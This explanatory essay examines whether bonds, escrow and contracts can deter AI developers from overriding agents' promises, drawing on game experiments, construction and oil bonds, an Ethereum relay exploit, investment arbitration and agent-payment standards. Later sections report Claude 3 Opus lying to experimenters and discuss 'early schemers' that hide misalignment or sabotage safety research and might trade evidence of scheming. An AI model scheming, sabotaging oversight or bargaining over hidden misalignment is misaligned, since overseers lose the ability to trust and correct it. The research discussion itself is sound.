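The table shows the models' average scores. A player scores zero if everyone cheats and 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

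| Model | No contracts | With contracts | With contracts, after the population adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 114% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9% | 106% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 45% | 37% |
| Average | 7% | 80% | 100% |

Scores can exceed 100% because a model can also earn points from the payments. GPT-4o, the oldest model, did worst, and both it and Qwen3-30B fell further behind as the population adapted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially did poorly because, according to Tewolde and colleagues, it was sometimes too nice. Its score improved as models that occasionally cheated became rarer.

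Weaker models did not need to write good contracts, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. But contracts may be too complicated for some models. In a separate test with the stag hunt, a game that mainly requires coordination, contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to cooperate reliably. A supplier that uses a cheap model to evaluate bonds might accept a bad one or reject a good one.

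The trust game is the most relevant to the production-line contract. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In this version, they choose at the same time. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10 points. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. A contract can make sharing worthwhile by transferring slightly more than 10 points from the second player to the investor if the second player keeps everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed contracts that supported cooperation 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

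The software enforced these contracts by monitoring every move and transferring the points, so nobody could refuse to pay. If it had detected cheating only half the time, deterring it in the trust game would have required a charge of 20 points, which is all the cheat has. At any lower detection rate, the necessary charge would have exceeded the cheat's points. The test also had no developers who could retrain an agent or change its instructions after it had accepted a contract. It therefore shows that language models can agree on payments that make cooperation worthwhile, but does not show whether they can cope with a developer that may interfere.

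CoopEval's results give reason to doubt that a developer's good reputation can replace part of the stake. When models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, average scores reached only 32%. They fell to 23% when the models also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. The models punished a bad record, cheating 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had cheated in the previous round. But they did not reward a good record, and cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

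If customers' agents behaved the same way, the developer could still lose business after a proven override, which is an assumption behind the $45.5 million stake. But it might gain little business from a clean record, in which case it would have less to lose and the stake would need to be larger.

### Offering a model money

In a January 2025 trial, a language model had to rely on a developer's promise. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected.

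When the researchers offered the model a deal, it accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated $4,000 as promised. But offering money changed the model's behavior no more than offering it a chance to take its objection directly to Fish.

This is weak evidence about whether the model believed the promise. The model might have thought the money was fictional and accepted anyway because it already wanted to object, or it might have fully believed the offer but cared more about being heard than about the donation. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to keep the payment the same and vary how well the model could check it, for example by letting it confirm with an outsider that the money was in escrow. The real donation cannot have influenced decisions the model had already made, although later models might learn of it and treat it as part of Anthropic's record.

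A model has good reason to doubt such offers. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick their AIs into revealing misalignment. Developers also often test models in simulated situations without telling them.

The researchers also offered the model a reward for objecting without promising not to retrain it afterwards. The 75% acceptance rate therefore does not measure the model's confidence in a promise not to override it.

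### Would a bond make people trust the agent?

A bond can deter a developer from overriding its agent without convincing a supplier to rely on that agent. Raub and Buskens describe a study of what makes buyers trust a seller, in which 125 students in Chicago, Utrecht and Tilburg compared pairs of imaginary used-car purchases. A good earlier experience with the dealer had the largest estimated effect, followed by friends' good experiences. Living in the area for longer, which gives the buyer more chance to reward or punish the dealer, mattered about half as much as the buyer's own good experience. They warn against comparing these effects too closely, because the estimates depend on the wording of each description. A similar study of purchasing managers suggested that the students' answers were not unusual.

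If suppliers think the same way, a developer's record could persuade them more than its bond does. But the used-car study did not test this directly, because none of its descriptions varied the dealer's warranty, which Raub and Buskens use as their example of a hostage.

Suppliers might also read more into a bond than its value justifies. Gautschi points out that if everyone is rational and fully informed, a trust game should turn out the same whether the second player chose not to post a hostage or never had the option. Raub suggests that people may instead see posting a hostage as kind and refusing to post one as unkind, and respond accordingly. In that case, even a small bond could win a supplier's trust. This would be dangerous if the supplier then built a $30 million production line, relying on a bond that barely affected the developer's decision.

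None of these experiments tested whether counterparties trust an AI agent more when its developer has posted a bond. A suitable test would need a real language model as the agent, one participant as its developer and another as a supplier. The developer could secretly change the agent's instructions after it had made a promise, and the supplier would decide how much to invest after dealing with the agent. The experimenters would vary the size of the bond, who receives it and how often they detect an override. They could then see whether bonds that increase the supplier's investment also lead the developer to override the agent less often.

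## What bonds and damages have done in other fields

Builders, oil companies and blockchain operators have posted stakes while facing much larger temptations to break their promises than any experimenter can offer. Governments have changed policies knowing that investors could make them pay damages. None of these cases involved a promise about an AI agent, but they give some idea of how much a bond changes the behavior of whoever posts it, and of what goes wrong when the bond is too large or too small.

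### Public works

The longest record comes from construction. The US government's rule on construction bonds, *28.102-1 General*, requires a performance bond and a payment bond on any federal building contract above $150,000. The performance bond guarantees the work, and the payment bond guarantees that the builder pays its workers and suppliers. On contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the agency only has to require protection for those payments, such as a bank's letter of credit.

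Bonded jobs are bigger than unbonded ones, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) avoids this problem by using data from 2005 to 2015, a period in which the threshold for requiring a bond changed. It rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in October 2010, so a $120,000 roof repair needed a bond in 2009 but not in 2011, for reasons unrelated to the job itself.

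In one study, bonding reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. A job that would otherwise have finished 40 days late would finish about four days sooner. Builders add the surety's premium to their bids, so the government pays for the bond. Even after subtracting the premiums, the savings came to about 4% of the budget for federal construction projects, and 16% for mid-size projects.

A bond could produce these gains by changing who gets the contract, because a builder that no surety will back cannot bid. It could also change how a given builder behaves, since the surety monitors the job and will demand repayment of anything it pays out. Giuffrida and Rovigatti found signs that sureties both select builders and monitor them, but they call this evidence only suggestive. A sharper test would compare the same builders on bonded and unbonded jobs. If the builders were equally late on both,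 the gains must have come from selection.

Selection would help a platform that has to choose among thousands of small agent developers. It would help a supplier much less if the supplier has already chosen its developer or needs an agent from one of the few largest companies. It might also favor the wrong quality. A surety judges whether a builder is competent and solvent, and incompetent builders are often late, but opportunistic overrides have little to do with competence.

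The threat of loss also addresses a different problem in construction. A builder that runs late usually loses money because its crew and machines can't move to the next job, whereas an AI developer profits from an override. The 10.5% figure therefore mostly measures how bonds affect problems that builders already want to avoid, and is weak evidence of how well a bond deters a profitable breach.

Giuffrida and Rovigatti's earlier paper, *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, separated the sureties' oversight from the bureaucratic checks of the government's contracting offices and found that the government's checks made outcomes worse. This supports monitoring by someone with money at stake, at least in construction, where the surety and the government both want the building finished. A surety backing a promise not to override an AI agent has a reason to keep the agent running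 even if it is dangerous, so someone else should judge the danger.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Unlike builders, who can usually pay for their delays, oil companies often can't pay for the damage they do. A well can pollute groundwater, and someone has to plug it once it runs dry and stops earning money. A small operator can go bankrupt and leave the bill to the state. Economists call this the "judgment-proof problem", according to an American Economic Association account of research on Texas drillers.

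Suppose an operator is worth $200,000 and one of its wells has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. A $60,000 repair would remove the danger and prevent $100,000 of expected damage, so it is worth making. But because the operator can't lose more than $200,000, the repair saves it only $20,000 on average, and the operator leaves the well as it is. An AI developer worth $30 million has the same reason to ignore damages of $100 million.

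A 2001 Texas law required operators to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. In the example, an insurer covering the other $800,000 would expect to pay out $80,000 if the operator did nothing. If the insurer adds that $80,000 to the premium for an unrepaired well, repairing the well saves the operator $100,000 in all, so the operator repairs it. This works only if the insurer can tell which wells are dangerous. In Texas, according to the American Economic Association, insurers looked at a driller's safety record and whether it could cover its environmental costs.

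Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative data to measure the law's effects. The law began to apply to each operator when its license came up for renewal, so Boomhower could compare operators already covered with those still waiting. Small companies' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small companies gave up. Some high-cost production stopped, and it may have been doing more harm than good. An earlier version of the paper estimated that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil output by about 4%.

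When the worst operators leave, the average improves even if nobody else becomes more careful. But output also fell among the companies that stayed, which suggests that the requirement changed behavior too. These companies had apparently been drilling wells that were worthwhile only if somebody else bore part of the risk.

For AI, this evidence bears more on the harm an agent could do than on the promises it makes, because groundwater pollution also hurts outsiders. The earlier developer, worth $1 billion, preferred a 5% risk of causing $5 billion of harm to losing $55.5 million by stopping its agent. If the law made it insure the $4 billion it could not pay, a well-informed insurer would charge about $200 million more if the agent kept running, so the developer would stop it. The Texas results suggest that companies do respond to this kind of pressure. Finding an insurer would be difficult,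 though, as the largest AI developers already can't buy all the cover they want.

A compulsory stake would also push some small AI developers out of business. When small firms closed in Texas, their share of the market went to companies with better environmental records. Nobody has shown that large AI developers keep their promises better than small ones, so a similar shift in AI might only leave suppliers with less choice.

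Texas has had less success in setting the size of its bonds. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains that the amount depends on how many wells a company has. Under the 2001 law, a company with 100 wells or more posts $250,000, which is at most $2,500 a well. Plugging a well usually costs many times that. The Texas Observer reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in the state in a single year. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, warned that taxpayers would have to pay for plugging the wells.

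If a company goes bankrupt without an adequate bond, there may be no other money to collect. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), said that there is often little money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs.

A platform for AI agents could easily make the same mistake, because brackets are simple to administer. Suppose it copied the Texas brackets and a developer's agents had made 100 promises like the one to buy valves. If the price of valves fell, the developer could gain $8 million by breaking all 100 and would forfeit $250,000. The promises would also tend to fail together, much as a slump in the oil price bankrupts many operators at once. The stake should therefore grow with each promise, even though this makes it more expensive to stop a dangerous agent that has made many promises.

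### The validator that accepted the penalty

A blockchain network can hold a participant's stake from the start and deduct penalties automatically, as Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, does. In April 2023 someone openly broke Ethereum's rules and paid the penalty because the gain was thousands of times larger.

Ethereum relies on operators called validators, who take turns adding a block of transactions to the shared record. Each validator must deposit 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $58,000. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to let specialists fill their blocks. The specialists' transactions are valuable and easy to steal, so a go-between called a relay hides them until the validator has signed a summary of the block, called a header. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks for the same turn, the network slashes its deposit.

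The victims were "sandwich bots", trading programs that buy just before another trader's large order and sell just after it, at that trader's expense. *Post mortem*, published by Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, reconstructs the theft. The attacker first placed orders that would tempt the bots to commit large sums. When its turn came, it signed a header with two fields set to zero. The relay tried to publish the block, and the network rejected it as invalid, but the relay still revealed the block's contents to the attacker.

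The attacker then built a second block that broke up the bots' trades and took their money. Normally this block would have had to compete with the relay's block for the network's approval, but the relay's block was invalid. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports an example that prosecutors later gave, in which a bot had swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of another currency when the attackers cut in.

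Flashbots put the gain at about $20 million. The U.S. Department of Justice put it at about $25 million when it later announced criminal charges in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. The penalty was much smaller. According to Kiln's *Ethereum anti slashing strategies*, a penalized validator at the time immediately lost 1/32 of its deposit, normally 1 ether, then smaller amounts over the roughly 36 days before it could leave. A security officer at another blockchain company, quoted by Unchained (2023), put the penalty at $1,800 and said he would take that trade.

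The deterrence condition is B ≥ G/p − L. Here the network was certain to detect the second signature, so p was 1. The attacker was anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so L was close to zero unless prosecutors identified the attacker. The stake (B) therefore had to be at least as large as the gain (G). The table uses the $25 million figure and values ether at $1,800.

| What the attacker might have lost | Value | How many times larger the gain was |
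|---|---|---|
| The immediate penalty, 1 ether | $1,800 | 13,900 |
| The validator's whole deposit, 32 ether | $57,600 | 434 |
| The money behind all 16 of the attackers' validators, 529.5 ether | $953,000 | 26 |
| A stake that would have deterred the attack | $25 million | 1 |

The figure of 16 validators comes from the indictment, as reported by Unchained. Even if the network had seized all the money behind them, the attackers would have kept more than $24 million. On the $20 million estimate, their gain was still 21 times the money behind all 16.

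Michael Sproul, who works on Ethereum software, stated the same condition when disclosing a related weakness. Sproul's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* describes such an attack as rational only if the profit exceeds the slashing penalty. So people in the field knew the penalty was weak, at least after the event. The security officer quoted by Unchained thought the system had been working only because of a gentlemen's agreement.

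The attackers created their own large prize, using eight bait transactions that drew the bots' money into a single block. A similar tactic could make any stake based on ordinary gains too small. A developer planning to break its agent's promises could first have the agent collect unusually large prepayments, or sign many contracts that would all become unprofitable at the same time. The contract could limit how much a supplier may prepay, or require a larger stake before the agent takes on more.

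Raising every validator's deposit to $25 million would have driven almost all of them away. The developers instead removed the opportunity to steal by releasing a patch less than three and a half hours after the relay's operators raised the alarm. With the patch, relays revealed a block's contents only after successfully publishing it. A participant in an online discussion, *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?*, argued similarly for a deeper change to Ethereum. Slashing may cost a validator much less than it can steal, but the theft earns nothing if the other validators refuse to approve a conflicting block.

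The valve contract could use the same idea. If the agreed price moved half as far as the market price, a fall in the market price from $50 to $40 would lower the agreed price to $45. The developer would then gain $40,000 by leaving instead of $80,000. With an even chance of proof, the necessary stake would fall from $160,000 to $80,000. The supplier would bear part of the price risk, but might prefer that to relying on a larger bond.

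While investigating, the developers found another opportunity that was harder to remove. A validator could request a block too late to publish it and still see its contents. They set a cutoff for requests two seconds into each turn, but some honest validators began to miss their turns, so they moved it to three seconds. Flashbots notes that an honest late request looks the same as a malicious one. Similarly, a crash and an override can look the same to a supplier.

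The criminal case shows that the law may add little to a stake that is too small. In May 2024, prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and conspiracy. A jury deadlocked in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on November 16, 2026, and there will be no retrial.

Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to its recipient. As Chowdhary explains, Clarke found that the false fields in the header did not affect the relay, which never read them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use". Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that did not make it fraud. The ruling covers only whether the evidence could support these charges. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency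 heist case* quotes her as leaving open whether the conduct "violated uncharged crimes".

A supplier with a written promise not to override an agent is in a better position than the bots' owners were, because the contract sets the terms of use and the supplier can claim for breach even if nobody lied. A platform that relied on slashing alone, with no contract, would be closer to Ethereum in 2023, and its developers could treat the penalty as the full price of breaking a rule.

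The reasoning about the header also matters for a register of model fingerprints. A developer who registered a false fingerprint that nobody checked might argue that it had misled no one. The supplier could still sue for breach, but a fraud claim, which may reach the people behind a bankrupt company, would be harder. It would help if something depended on the register, such as the release of part of the stake after a monthly check.

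### Governments that pay for changing course

Most of the evidence on safety overrides concerns governments. *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018) counts more than three thousand agreements that let multinational companies sue a government before an international tribunal. A company that loses money when a government changes its policy can claim damages. Like the developer, the government then has to decide whether to prevent a harm when doing so may mean a large payment. Critics argue that governments hesitate as a result, which they call "regulatory chill".

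Germany is the best-known case of a government that reversed a policy and paid compensation for it. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it decided to close all its nuclear reactors by the end of 2022, only months after it had extended their operating lives. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company that part-owned two of the plants, began an international arbitration in 2012, and it and other operators went to Germany's constitutional court. In 2016 that court largely upheld the closures but found that the operators deserved some compensation. In 2021 the government settled all the disputes for about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

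The prospect of paying billions did not stop the closures. But Germany decided on them long before it knew the amount, and €2.43 billion is well under 1% of annual federal spending. Whether the closures made Germans safer is disputed, partly because coal plants supplied some of the missing power. The case is therefore evidence that a rich government will pay to change course, but it does not settle whether Germany was right to do so.

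The court's approach resembles a moderate charge for an open override. Germany could close the reactors but owed the operators compensation for some of their losses, a sum too small to deter the closure.

The tobacco cases offer clearer evidence about hesitation. In 2011 Australia passed a law requiring plain cigarette packs, without logos or brand colors. Philip Morris had already shifted the ownership of its Australian subsidiary so that it could sue under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The law took effect in December 2012 while the case was pending, and in December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim without deciding whether the law broke the treaty. Philip Morris also brought a case against Uruguay over graphic health warnings. Uruguay won in July 2016 and kept its rules. Rimmer, in *The Chilling Effect*, treats the Australian ruling as guidance on abuse of process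 and the Uruguay case as guidance on the substance.

In February 2013, New Zealand's government announced that it would also adopt plain packaging, but would first wait to see how the legal challenges to Australia's law turned out. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, two months after Uruguay's victory, and it took effect in 2018. Crosbie (2016) compared Australia and New Zealand in a dissertation on the tobacco industry's use of trade law. The comparison is useful because the two countries are similar in wealth and law, and New Zealand delayed even though Philip Morris had sued Australia and not New Zealand.

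It is hard to say how much of the delay the lawsuits caused. New Zealand's government may have had other reasons for moving slowly and used the lawsuits as an excuse. But it gave the lawsuits as its reason, and it acted soon after Philip Morris lost.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) takes the opposite view. Critics had cited the two Philip Morris cases as perfect examples of regulatory chill, yet Australia and Uruguay both won, and Uruguay would most likely recover its legal costs. These wins are good evidence against the fear that tribunals would strike down tobacco laws, but weaker evidence against the claim that other governments hesitated, because a government that drops or postpones a law gives an investor nothing to sue over. Philip Morris could also gain from a delay without winning, because it could keep selling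 branded packs until plain packaging took effect.

To find that kind of hesitation, researchers have to look at many countries, including those that no one sued. Carolina Moehlecke did this in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2019). According to PoliSciData's summary, investment disputes delayed policies in both developed and developing countries, though which policies varied by country. The companies' power had definite limits. This fits the tobacco story better than either extreme does, since New Zealand passed its law, but late.

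Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, argues that the debate has focused too much on tobacco packaging, and that climate policy is at greater risk. Fossil fuel companies could copy the tobacco industry by suing one country to slow down others, and they wouldn't have to win for this to work. Tienhaara uses legal and political analysis to explain how the tactic could work, but doesn't measure how often it does.

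Britain and Ireland passed plain packaging laws in March 2015 without waiting for Philip Morris's suit against Australia to end. Together with the cases of Australia, Uruguay and Germany, this is good evidence that the threat of a large payment does not usually stop a determined government. There is still evidence that such threats delay some policies in some countries.

### From a government to an AI company

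A company would probably hesitate more than these governments did. Lung cancer in New Zealand harms voters whose treatment the state largely pays for, so the government bears much of the harm it fails to prevent. A developer may bear only a tenth of such harm. A government that bore all the harm and knew it would have to pay €2.43 billion would act once it expected to prevent more harm than that. A company that bore a tenth of the harm and faced the same payment would wait until it expected to prevent about €24 billion in harm. A government can also raise taxes to pay an award, whereas a €2.43 billion forfeit would bankrupt most companies.

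Delay is also more dangerous for the company. New Zealand took about three and a half years to pass its law, but the harm from waiting built up gradually because smoking does its damage slowly. An AI agent that is attacking other companies' computers could do most of its damage in a day.

Governments also have to regulate in public, so their record cannot show how often a penalty on open overrides would lead a developer to repair its agent in secret.

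The tobacco cases suggest some ways to limit hesitation. New Zealand acted once it could see how tribunals treated such laws, but those rulings had taken four to six years. A bond contract could require its fact-finder to decide within weeks whether an override was justified and to publish the reasons, so that other developers would know what they could safely do. It could also require a supplier to pay the developer's costs after a baseless claim, which would give a supplier that expected to lose less reason to threaten one.

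A contract could also exempt a category of decisions in advance. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, allowed each member to bar investors' claims over tobacco control. A bond contract could exempt any pause that an independent evaluator orders, or any repair of a security flaw that an outsider has confirmed. Such specific exemptions would be harder to abuse than a general exemption for safety.

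An AI company's hesitation would be easier to measure than a government's. Many developers receive the same warnings, for example when a researcher reports a flaw that affects several companies' agents. An evaluator with access to their records could check whether those with large stakes took longer to pause their agents. If they did, the stakes are too high for open overrides, and the evaluator would know this before a serious accident.

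## What AI developers and agent platforms have staked so far

No AI developer appears to have posted money that it would lose for overriding its own agent. A private contract could contain such a stake without outsiders knowing, but no developer had announced one by early December 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, examines how agents from different organizations can fail when they deal with each other. It excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which would include overriding an agent.

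Builders of agent marketplaces have designed ways to hold money as security against bad work, which would sometimes also penalize overriding an agent. Some researchers want developers to back their promises to AIs with money.

### One job under the Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which sets rules for who holds the money while an agent does a job and who pays if the job goes wrong. In its example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

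Andy's AI assistant sends the request to another company's agent and offers a fee of 50 cents. The agent asks for $2, both sides sign an agreement, and Andy's $2 goes into escrow. The $10 to be exchanged is harder to protect because the agent needs it before anyone can check the work. An underwriter assesses the job and offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents, provided the agent's company locks up $1 as collateral. Once Andy has paid and the company has posted the collateral, the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10. The agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.

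If the job succeeds, the company keeps its fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back and can claim for his loss up to the policy's limit, and the company may forfeit the $1. If the company refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead by signing that he bears the whole risk.

The collateral in this example is much too small to deter theft. A company that kept the $10 would lose its $1 collateral and the $2 fee, leaving it $7 better off than if it had done the job. Andy would still recover his money, because the underwriter covers what the collateral does not. But ARS defines no step for the underwriter to recover that money from the company, so the cover works more like insurance than a surety bond.

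The evaluator judges only the outcome. As long as the agreement covers the result, the company loses the same dollar whether its agent made a mistake or its engineers told the agent to send the money elsewhere. This suits Andy, who doesn't have to prove an override. But if the company switches its agent off and the job ends before anyone releases the $10, the company gets its collateral back and loses only a fee it had not yet earned. After the release, a shutdown counts as a failure like any other.

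Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected loss, clients bought cover for about 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. When the premium was doubled, clients covered about 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter did best with a markup of 60%, which left it with $9,431. An underwriter that failed to recognize any risk charged nothing, covered 82% of jobs and lost $67,483.

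The demand for collateral also prevented between 12% and 23% of failures in the simulation, because providers often refused to post a large deposit for a risky job and some of those jobs then never happened. Providers did not become more careful, since each had a fixed chance of failing and could not choose to cheat. Hua and colleagues assumed the refusal rates and did not try to match real markets. Their results show how underwriting could go wrong at different prices, but they are not evidence that collateral deters anyone from an override.

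### What the Ethereum standards record and hold

ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are draft standards for agents that find and pay each other through a blockchain. Both were in use on several blockchains by September 2026, according to Moonbeam.

The version of *ERC-8004* drafted by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) defines three public registers. The first, for identity, gives each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address. The second records that a client has permission to review an agent's work, but the review itself is stored elsewhere. The third records requests for independent checks and their results, scored from 0 to 100. The registers hold no money, and the standard leaves any slashing to whoever runs the checks. The identity register does not list the model behind an agent, so a developer could replace the model and keep the agent's number and good reviews.

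*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the standard at the center of the dispute over who should receive an agent's bond, provides for only the client's money to be held in escrow. It requires each job to have a deadline and an evaluator who can release the money. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets the money back, so a provider that switches its agent off loses only the fee.

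In the valve case the developer would be the client. Suppose its purchasing agent pays $50,000 into escrow for each monthly order. This protects the supplier after delivery, because the developer cannot take the money back by retraining the agent. But the standard lets a client act as its own evaluator. If the purchasing agent has that role and the developer switches it off after the valves arrive, nobody approves the delivery, the deadline passes and the $50,000 returns to the developer. The supplier should insist on an outside evaluator, and even then it could lose the full price if the evaluator is late. The escrow does not cover orders for the following months.

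A marketplace could add a provider's bond through a "hook", an optional program that runs before and after most steps of a job. Crapis and colleagues deliberately forbid hooks on the refund after a missed deadline, so that a faulty hook can never block it. But if a provider's developer switches its agent off, the job is likely to end in a missed deadline, which the bond program would need some other way to detect.

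A participant in the forum discussion of the draft *ERC-8183* proposes that evaluators also post a stake, which they would lose if they consistently made bad decisions. The same participant proposes assigning evaluators partly at random so that a client cannot pick a friendly one.

Some builders do confiscate deposits for dishonest computing. In the forum thread on the other standard, *ERC-8004*, one of them describes AgentChain, where a worker locks up collateral, runs a computation and returns the result. If anyone disputes the result, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes about 11 rounds for a computation of 4 billion steps, and the loser's bond goes to the winner. This could catch a developer that promised to run one model and secretly ran another, but not one that gave the right model new instructions, because the computation would still be correct.

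BlockEden.xyz's *ERC-8220 and the Immutable Seal* (2026) describes a penalty closer to what a non-override promise needs. The developer registers a fingerprint of its model's weights, and validators lose a deposit if they vouch for a file that doesn't match. This penalizes a false statement about which model is in place, but the loss falls on the validators, not the developer. Someone could also swap the model while it is answering requests, and the swap might go unnoticed until after the challenge period ends. A cryptographic proof with every answer would expose the swap, but BlockEden.xyz considers such proofs still out of reach in 2026 for a 72-billion-parameter model that answers in real time.

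### Contracts that block the breach

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) tries to make a breach impossible instead of expensive. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family puts a passport and the agency's €300 fee into the Airlock, a program whose code both sides can inspect. The contract limits spending on the trip to €2,000 and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. Every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model both sides chose.

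Before the agent can book or send anything, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break these terms. The Airlock carries out the action only after checking that the proof is valid. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same 5. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent has booked every night and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that the work is complete and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the fee back.

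Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold even for a malicious agent, provided that the Airlock works and the tools behave as the contract describes. The terms therefore hold even if the agency has retrained its agent to favor the partner hotel. For a promise not to do something, this is better than any penalty, because a larger gain from breaking the promise does not help the developer get past the check.

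A promise to act is harder to enforce this way. The Airlock can block a booking, but it cannot make the agent look for a hotel. The agent runs inside the Airlock, but its model may run on an outside service that the agency controls. If a better-paying customer appears, the agency can switch the model off and lose only the €300.

The Airlock also has a controller that runs between the agent's actions and can take steps the parties agreed on beforehand. In principle, a valve contract could have the controller use $600,000 in escrow to place any monthly order that the agent had not placed. The developer would then gain nothing by switching the agent off, but it also couldn't stop the orders for a good reason unless the contract allowed it. A controller that can only buy valves is much less worrying than an agent that nobody can correct, but this design still ties up the full price. If the promise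 depends on how many valves the warehouse needs, the Airlock also needs stock figures, and a proof based on false figures from the developer would still pass.

Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance for failures that the Airlock cannot prevent, but leave their design to later work.

The table compares the schemes when the developer's agent is the one doing the job.

| Scheme | Money held | Agent fails | Developer interferes | Developer switches the agent off |
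|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | Client's fee, provider's collateral | Developer loses the fee, and the collateral if the agreement covers the failure | Same as a failure | Developer loses the fee; the collateral is at risk only after the client's money has gone out |
| ERC-8004 | None | Bad reviews | Bad reviews, if clients notice | Perhaps bad reviews |
| ERC-8183 | Client's payment | Developer loses the fee | Developer loses the fee if the evaluator rejects the work | Developer loses the fee |
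| Registered weights with slashing | Validators' deposits | No loss | Validators lose if they vouch for the wrong model | No loss |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Client's payment | Developer loses the fee | Airlock blocks forbidden actions; developer loses the fee if the work stays unfinished | Developer loses the fee |

These schemes mainly protect a client's payment or money the client hands to an agent. The valve supplier mainly risks the money it spends on its own tooling, which no escrow in the table would reimburse.

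### Promises made to the AI itself

A developer can also make promises to its own AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI whose goals conflict with its developer's but which is too weak to seize power. Such an AI can expect to be replaced by a more capable successor that may not share its goals, so it might accept payment for helping people, for example by revealing its misalignment, ending its sabotage of safety research or reporting security flaws.

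The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees could spend some of the money as the AI wished once people had verified part of the work. Most of it would stay invested in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, perhaps years later and with much better tools for examining the AI.

As with the torn banknote, the developer has already paid and saves nothing by breaking its word. The AI has to trust the foundation more than the developer. The weak point is the eventual verdict on whether the AI cheated, since the developer holds most of the records of what the AI did. If unpaid money went back to the developer, the developer would have a reason to conclude that the AI had cheated, so the foundation should send that money elsewhere. The donation isn't a stake against overrides either, because the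 developer could retrain the AI the day after the deal without losing any more money.

Transformer points out that offering an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might teach it to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

Such deals may offer too little to gain, for instance because an AI company cannot promise what belongs to governments or future generations. The AI may doubt that people will keep their promises. People may be unable to tell whether the AI has delivered, which is a small problem if the deal is for evidence of misalignment but a serious one if it is for years of honest research. A generous offer can make up for some doubt, unless it is too generous to believe. Small, immediate rewards avoid much of the difficulty, because nobody can take back computing time that the AI has already used.

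### Why an AI may be unable to check a bond

The valve supplier can phone the bank to check that the developer's bond exists. An AI cannot rely on such a check, because its developer controls what it sees and could show it forgeries. Readers raised the same problem about the contracts with trusted people. Digital signatures do not solve it. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden says he knows of no scheme that would let a language model verify a cryptographic key without outside tools, which the developer may have tampered with.

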